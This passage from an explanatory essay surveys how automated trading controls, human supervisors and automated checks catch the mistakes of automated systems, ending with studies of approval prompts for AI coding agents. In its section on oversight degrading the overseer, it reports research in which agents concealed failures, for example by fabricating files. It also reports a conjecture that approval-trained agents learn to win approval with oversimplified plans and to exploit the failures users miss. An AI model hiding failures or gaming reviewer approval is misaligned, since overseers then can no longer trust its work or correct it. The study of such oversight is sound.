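If the ratio of strategies to traders is well above 1, traders rarely use the same strategy, and their purchases and sales mostly cancel out. If it is below 1, many traders share a strategy and act together without meaning to. Johnson and colleagues associate this crowded state with machines, because an algorithm that has to act in milliseconds can't use much history, and $m$, the amount of history a strategy uses, is therefore small. With 100 traders and $m=9$, there are 1,024 strategies, or about ten for each trader. With $m=3$, there are 16, or about six traders for each strategy.

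Crowding makes price swings larger. If 100 traders act independently, the number of buyers typically differs from the number of sellers by about 10, the square root of 100, but if they all act together the difference is 100. In the model, swings grow roughly with $\sqrt{N}$ in the diverse state and with $N$ in the crowded one, where $N$ is the number of traders.

The model reproduces the pattern in the data, but that doesn't show that the pattern has this cause. The data didn't identify who made each trade, so Johnson and colleagues inferred the all-machine phase from timing alone.

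Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, used the same definition and blamed market rules. They studied 5,140 jumps from four especially volatile months and attributed 67.85% to intermarket sweep orders. US rules protect the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the prices behind it. A trader using a sweep order takes the best price on every exchange at once, then works through the remaining orders on one exchange, even if those left on other exchanges have better prices. In October 2008 this cut Goldman Sachs's share price by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds, and the price immediately recovered. If Golub and colleagues are right, regulators could prevent many jumps by protecting more than the best price on each exchange, without slowing anyone down.

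In *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017) argue that large market orders were the main cause of at least 60% of the 5,529 price jumps they examined from 2007 and 2008. A person can send such an order as easily as a program can. The 60% figure is less decisive than it sounds, because a single order moved the price by at least 0.5% in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, but a jump is defined by a 0.8% move. A single order moved the price that far in 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes. The data also recorded time only to the second, which is coarse for events that can last 25 milliseconds.

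Henrichs and colleagues repeated the analysis with much finer timing for 100 stocks in each of two later years. They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, a third of them on a single day when small investors were driving up certain shares. The biggest price steps tended to involve less trading than smaller ones. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened before the jumps began. This suggests that an order often counts as large only because traders have just cancelled the orders that would have absorbed it. The pattern looked similar in 2007–08, when people still did more of the trading, and in 2021, when machines did nearly all of it.

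That last result is the best evidence against a special machine phase. It isn't conclusive, because the studies used different stocks and Henrichs and colleagues didn't have the full order book. A brief shortage of waiting orders still seems to me the simplest explanation of the evidence so far. It also fits the sweep orders, which do the most damage when few orders are waiting.

Nobody can intervene during such a jump, so the dispute over its cause matters for what regulators do beforehand. If the cause is similar algorithms making the same trades at once, regulators might encourage more variety among algorithms. If the cause is thin order books, they can stop trades at prices far from recent ones, whoever sends the order.

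### Limits, halts and slower markets

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if its price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. Brokers must review these controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

The rule already applied when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and judged them good enough, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). In the UK, Citigroup paid the FCA £27.8 million. It also paid the PRA, the country's banking regulator, £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice*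 (2024). These cases show that having a rule is not enough, but we can't tell from them how many accidents such limits have prevented, because blocked orders rarely make the news.

A month after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share moved 10% in five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, as CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. Such a halt acts after the price has moved. US regulators later replaced these halts with price bands, which prevent trades too far from the recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Bands would have prevented the sales at a penny a share during the Flash Crash.

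The US also had market-wide halts in 2010, but the Flash Crash didn't trigger them. The rules adopted afterwards halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. That would have stopped the Flash Crash partway down.

Some of the evidence that trading halts calm markets comes from the exchanges that impose them. In December 2018 CME imposed several ten-second pauses on falling share futures, during which it accepted limit orders but rejected market orders. CME said the pauses prevented even harder falls, according to investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018). This is plausible, but nobody knows how prices would have moved without the pauses. After the Flash Crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in every market, which would at least prevent firms from stopping one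 by one again.

Some trading halts bring a person back into the decision loop. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange switched a share from automatic trading to a manual auction if its price moved too far. For up to a minute or two, a designated market maker could look for buyers or buy the shares themselves. *SEC to use 6 May slump to push reforms*, from The TRADE, quotes the broker Bernie McSherry as saying that "you only need specialists four or five times in a decade". His firm had a large presence on the exchange floor, so he had an interest in making this argument. Even if he was right, an exchange has to keep specialists trained and paid for all of the roughly 2,500 trading days in a decade to have them available on the four or five when they are needed.

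European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which cancels all their waiting orders at once. This would have helped the Citigroup trader, who needed several attempts to cancel. It would have helped Knight only if somebody had been willing to use it before knowing what was wrong. A kill switch also can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned billions of dollars of shares it didn't want.

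**Batch auctions.** Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so even a tiny lead is worth money. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $10.00 when news makes it worth $10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while faster traders try to buy the share, and whoever's message arrives first wins the five cents. Firms spend heavily to win these races. Golub and colleagues mention a $300 million project to cut five milliseconds from transatlantic communication.

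In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a different design, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them at a single price. The market maker usually has time to cancel the outdated offer. If not, several traders bid for it, the price rises towards $10.05, and the highest bidder wins. A trader with a lead of a tenth of a millisecond benefits only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond before the auction, which happens one time in a thousand.

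Kirilenko and colleagues found signs of the problem that batch auctions are meant to address. In the three days before the Flash Crash, prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders were net buyers. This fits the theory that fast traders take outdated offers before slower traders can change them, though it doesn't test the auctions. An auction every tenth of a second is still far too fast for anyone to approve individual orders. But auctions make speed less profitable, so the fastest firm would have less to lose if an exchange lengthened the interval. CME's five-second pause was in effect one long batch auction, since orders collected while trading stopped and an auction then set the price.

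### What other settings can copy

Exchanges can do all this because a single operator runs each order book and can stop every trader in it, every trade in a share has a price that a computer can compare with the last one, and exchange rules allow operators to cancel trades afterwards. Even with these advantages, pausing the E-mini didn't protect individual shares, and US regulators had to coordinate halts across exchanges.

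An AI agent that orders supplies, emails a customer and edits a database uses three systems that may have three different owners, none of whom sees everything the agent does. Email also has no equivalent of a 10% price move to signal that something is wrong. The agent could send a customer someone else's medical records in a message of normal length at a normal time of day, and nobody could cancel the message the way an exchange cancels a trade.

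A company can still copy some controls from trading for its own agents. It can connect spending limits to the payment system, so that reaching a limit stops the agent instead of only triggering a warning. It can also compare what goes into a system with what comes out. Knight's router received 212 orders and sent out millions, so a simple count would have exposed the fault even if nobody understood Power Peg. The same check would catch an agent that receives one request for headphones and makes 40 payments. Like Citigroup's algorithm, an agent can also start slowly, sending ten of 5,000 emails and waiting an hour before sending the rest. And the company can decide in advance who may disconnect an agent without first explaining what is wrong with it.

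Stopping agents from different companies is harder. If each company's purchasing agents halt when prices look strange, the suppliers that depend on them may lose all their customers at once, much as some shares lost their buyers in 2010. A payment network could block many agents' payments at the same time, and an AI company could shut off every agent that runs on its models. But neither could pause a whole industry for five seconds and then restart it for everyone at once.

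## How supervising automation weakens attention and skill

The Citigroup trader had time to read all 711 warnings but overrode them without reaching the end of the list. Besides time, a good supervisor needs to pay attention and know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Research on automation suggests that supervising a reliable machine can weaken both attention and knowledge.

### Bainbridge's ironies

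Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants, set out the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An engineer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the engineer couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

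Suppose an operator corrects 1,000 faults a year by hand, 20 of them hard. If a controller takes over the 980 easy ones, she still has to correct the 20 hard ones, but with only 2% of her former practice. A better controller that also handles 15 of the hard ones leaves her with five faults a year, probably the hardest.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that this skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. The operator may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong by the time they take over.

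An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades under automation, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, which later operators would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, but operators have no time for that in an emergency.

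If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person is poorly placed to check those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even that can be hard, because an automatic controller may compensate for a growing fault and hide it until the fault is out of control.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. She ran no experiment to test her argument, but other researchers have tested parts of it.

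### Attention, awareness and trust

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer ticking round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. This is a little too strong, because Mackworth's observers kept catching most of the jumps, but catching most faults isn't good enough if a single missed one can wreck a plant.

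Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. They can also make the operator keep a log, though Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Like an alarm, an approval prompt calls for the user's attention. The half-hour limit therefore applies more directly to someone watching an agent's actions scroll past than to someone answering prompts, who is more likely to suffer from approval fatigue.

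A person can also be alert and still not know what is going on. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the program failed, participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Participants did not report a significantly lighter workload when the program did more. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it.

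Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to do the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied missed problems in 1993 by having participants fly a simple flight simulation while a program monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. In this experiment, the consistency that engineers want from a machine discouraged people from checking it. The participants also had other tasks to do, as most people who supervise AI agents will.

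### Better routine work, worse recovery

The more a system does, the more it tends to help when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The idea comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom helped write the meta-analysis, defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation).

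The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and compared this order with how well people performed. It measured the match with Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With three systems, there are three pairs. If performance improves with each step up in automation, all three pairs match and $\tau$ is 1. If the two most automated systems swap places, two pairs match and one doesn't, so $\tau$ is 0.33. If performance gets worse with each step, $\tau$ is –1.

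| Measure | Experiments | Average $\tau$ as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | –0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | –0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | –0.24 |

The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. All the figures measure how consistently automation helped or hurt, but not how much, because the meta-analysis used only the order of the results.

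Automation seemed to do most harm when it went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do. In the experiments that included this shift, the figure for performance after a failure was –0.90. Only two of them appear to have measured this, so the finding needs more support. If it is right, it matters for AI agents, which are designed to choose and act.

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and trained professionals may cope better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and didn't find the predicted trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test of the effect. In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers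 can't use experiments on simple systems to predict how people will perform in complex ones.

Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also studied a complex control task and found that the highest level of automation gave the lowest workload and the most consistent performance, even during disruptions. But a disruption isn't necessarily a failure of the automation, and the lumberjack effect occurs when the automation fails.

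The trade-off is therefore fairly well established for simple laboratory tasks but uncertain for experts doing complex work. Supervising an agent is often complex, but many of the people who do it have far less training than nuclear operators.

### Whether experts lose their skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the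 three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study can't show that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection fell most at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency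 of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. It's also unclear whether the clinics randomly assigned all the later patients to go without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

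Even if AI caused the drop, three months seems a very short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without AI. A doctor could probably reverse such a lapse of effort much faster than a loss of ability.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, to see what happened once they stopped using it. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than adenoma detection because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

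| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have lasted only while they alternated between working with and without AI. But the Norwegian figures do not rule out some lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

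Kudo, Ide and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found that adenoma detection without AI didn't decline. This counts against the idea that skill drops whenever doctors alternate between working with and without AI, although ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss. The skill retention section of *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one.

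Randomised experiments can establish causes more firmly, but those run so far have lasted minutes rather than years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had one group solve fraction problems with an AI assistant and another group without one. They then took the assistant away and set both groups three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had not. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the practice round, which weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the unaided group and only 3% of the AI group.

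A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Most of the AI users had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain this result.

The unaided group had also just worked through 11 problems, so the AI users may simply have missed practice. That fits Bainbridge's argument, but missing 15 minutes of practice is very different from losing an established skill. Also, no participants in these experiments were supervising an agent.

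### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes on more of the work, its users practise less and know less about what is happening, and they then start to rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, so users have little reason to give them up. Beginners may never learn the skills that a good reviewer needs.

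Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a feedback loop could make agents harder to oversee. AI companies train models partly on human feedback, and they often judge agents by how users respond. A tired user may approve a plan she would have questioned when alert. If the company counts her approval as a sign of a good plan, training will favour whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Users then review even less carefully, and their approvals become less informative.

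Suppose an agent writes 1,000 detailed plans, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. A reviewer rejects 80 of the flawed plans and approves everything else, so the approval rate is 92%. Another version of the agent writes short, confident summaries, and the same reviewer spots only 20% of the flawed plans. If this version also writes 100 flawed plans, she approves 98% of its work. If it writes 200, she still approves 96%, and 160 flawed plans get through instead of 20. A company that trains its agent to maximize approval would choose this second version, even though it makes twice as many mistakes.

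This outcome can occur without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of quality. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures users tend to miss. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

Researchers have measured some parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, which shows that approval and quality can diverge. But the full loop is still a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", and their paper contains no new data. To test it, a company would have to follow several versions of an agent and compare users' approvals with an independent count of the agent's mistakes.

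The loop also depends on users' approvals reaching training. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies are moving towards feedback from other AI models, and they see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct agents. But the shift would also weaken the loop, because fewer careless approvals would influence training.

### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, since people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete and may learn the same about agents. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also cite developers who say they struggle to stay attentive, and a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They argue that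 agents are improving too fast for people to adapt in time.

The contrast with search engines is convincing, but the evidence of harm is weaker. Liu and colleagues point out that the brain study had a small sample, and its result may only show that people do less mental work when they have help. The Norwegian and Japanese results suggest that people can use AI without a lasting loss of skill. But those doctors still did the whole procedure by hand while the AI marked spots on a screen, which is practice that someone who hands an entire task to an agent doesn't get.

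Adapting can also make a supervisor less careful. After 500 actions without a mistake, she can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 0.6%, if the actions are independent and equally likely to go wrong. But she can't tell from those successes how much damage a mistake would do. Checking less is sensible if each action is a $50 order, but if a mistake could cost $1 million, even an error rate of 0.3% means an expected loss of $3,000 per action, which would justify a lot of checking.

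### Whether the lost skills still matter

People have given up many skills once machines became reliable, often with little harm, and reviewing an agent's work may be another. Mitchell and colleagues address a version of this argument, in which oversight becomes obsolete as alignment improves and agents more reliably do what people intend. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that no agent can be perfect for users whose needs conflict. These are reasons to keep overseers, but they don't establish which skills those overseers must keep.

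According to Bainbridge, if shutting down a process is cheap and simple, a machine can do it automatically, and nobody needs the skill to take over. If the process can fail disastrously within seconds, only an automatic response will be fast enough, and engineers shouldn't build the system unless they can make that response reliable. Human skill matters most when the process can't simply stop and people have at least a few minutes to act, as with an aircraft in the air. A shopping agent can stop at any time, so a shopper loses little by forgetting how to compare headphones. A hospital has to keep treating patients when its staff-scheduling agent fails, so someone there still needs to know how to schedule staff. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automation may need the most investment in training its operators, because they get so little practice.

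Skill can also matter while the AI is working. In the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, and the doctor steers the camera. Similarly, a programmer who reviews an agent's code uses much of the knowledge she once used to write code. Her employer can safely let that knowledge fade only if something else catches the agent's mistakes at least as well as she does.

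## What a human check adds to an automated one

If software checks every action before an agent takes it, a human reviewer helps only by catching mistakes that the software misses. These may be far fewer than the total she catches.

### Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask users for approval by default before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these prompts with an automated check for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the check with people.

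Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

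The check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped only six that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could block a command, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The person adds six commands, or 0.6 percentage points, to what the check stops on its own. Six is a small count, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.2 points. The check adds 76 points to what people stop on their own.

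Whether 0.6 points is worth having depends on the stakes. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, people would have to answer about 1.76 million prompts to stop one dangerous command that the automated check had allowed. At five seconds a prompt and $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $240,000. A company might pay that to protect the only copy of its customer records, but not a folder of temporary files.

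The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits the earlier research on fading attention. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

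Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want this result, since agents get more done when they don't stop for approval. The testers weren't protecting their own work, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Nobody tested a person and the automated check together. People who answer fewer prompts might read them more closely, or they might relax because they know that software is also checking.

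The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the check blocks harmless ones. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, which suggests that the check doesn't block indiscriminately.

The experiment's most important limitation is that it measured typical review, and a careful reviewer may do much better. Anthropic accepts this. It wrote in an earlier post that the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

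### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They are willing to refuse some things, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work.

A plan is easier to judge because the user can compare it with what she wanted. A rejection may only mean that she wants something changed, so the 39% isn't a count of dangers caught. People generally seem to concentrate on what should be done. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

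A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. For these users, the automated check often added a check where there had been none.

Anthropic also had a model check real sessions from May and June 2026 for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The sessions came from users who had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

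These sessions weren't randomly assigned. Users may have kept manual approval because they worked on riskier systems. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode produced 50 harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 automatic ones, the rates would be about 6.3% and 2.4% despite the equal number of harmful sessions. The figures show that an approval prompt often fails to prevent serious damage, but they are weak evidence that the automated check prevents more of it.

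Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

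Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving every action and instead step in when something needs correcting. But part of the rise may be mechanical, since users who have to approve every action can refuse at the prompt and rarely need to interrupt. Users interrupted mainly for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17%. Nobody knows how many of the uninterrupted turns contained something that a user should have stopped.

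Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including reading passwords and running destructive commands. It found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. A developer can review the finished code carefully and still not notice that the agent read a password file while writing it.

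Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative.

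### People and machines deciding together

Coding agents are new, but researchers have spent years comparing people, machines and combinations of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured the differences with Hedges' $g$, which is approximately

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score of the combination} - \text{average score of the alternative}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

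A positive $g$ means that the person and the AI together did better than the baseline, which is either the person alone or the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The second baseline is harder to beat, and it is the one that matters to a company that could use the AI alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used 420 papers to repeat their exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

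| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of the person and the AI | –0.23 | –0.35 |

Two analyses found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The analyses share almost none of their studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included an AI working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for that analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

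The averages in the 2024 data combine two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on people alone ($g$ = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI alone ($g$ = –0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

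| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, so both tasks left room for improvement. With the birds, people achieved most of that improvement by trusting the AI in the right cases. With the reviews, they wrongly overruled the AI so often that they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

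In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. The 0.6-point gain is based on a different arrangement, in which the person can block an action but can't release one that the automated check has blocked. The person's mistakes then can't make the system less safe than the check alone, but they can block harmless actions.

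*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that people who may overrule software's warnings can approve actions it was right to flag. People who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were part of the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. A group of 34 reviewed every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group of 44, a model handled routine actions and passed on ten that it considered questionable, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

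Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required. People usefully let nearly all the required actions through. Some of their other approvals may also have been sensible. For example, 84% of the second group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Yan counted this as overreach because it went beyond the assigned task, so the score partly measures whether people kept the assistant to that task.

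### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake and often little experience, so it helps to look at professionals doing their own jobs. In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. It then recommends release or detention, and the judge decides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied these decisions in a large city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023).

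The judges there overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. A lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because she releases more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, since nobody can observe this. For that, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released far more people than others.

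At the same release rate, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The result depends on estimates for detained defendants, but it held up under several estimation methods.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overruled it about as often, in similar cases. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an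 unrelated case in which someone had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations only 70% of the time. They would mostly have done better to overrule it less often, whereas Claude Code's users, with their 97% approval rate, may overrule the machine too rarely. Urging reviewers to be more sceptical won't help if they can't tell which recommendations are wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about officials in general.

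An employer could measure how well each reviewer does and let only the best ones overrule the software. That requires many decisions with known outcomes, which courts have and most companies supervising agents don't yet.

### Catching different mistakes

A second checker who can only block actions adds

$$\text{share the first check misses} \times \text{share of those misses that the second catches}$$

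In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands (11.0%), and people caught six of those 116 (5.2%). Multiplying the two rates gives the 0.6 percentage points that human review added. A reviewer's overall detection rate doesn't determine this gain, because someone who catches 80% of all dangerous commands adds nothing if the software also catches those same commands.

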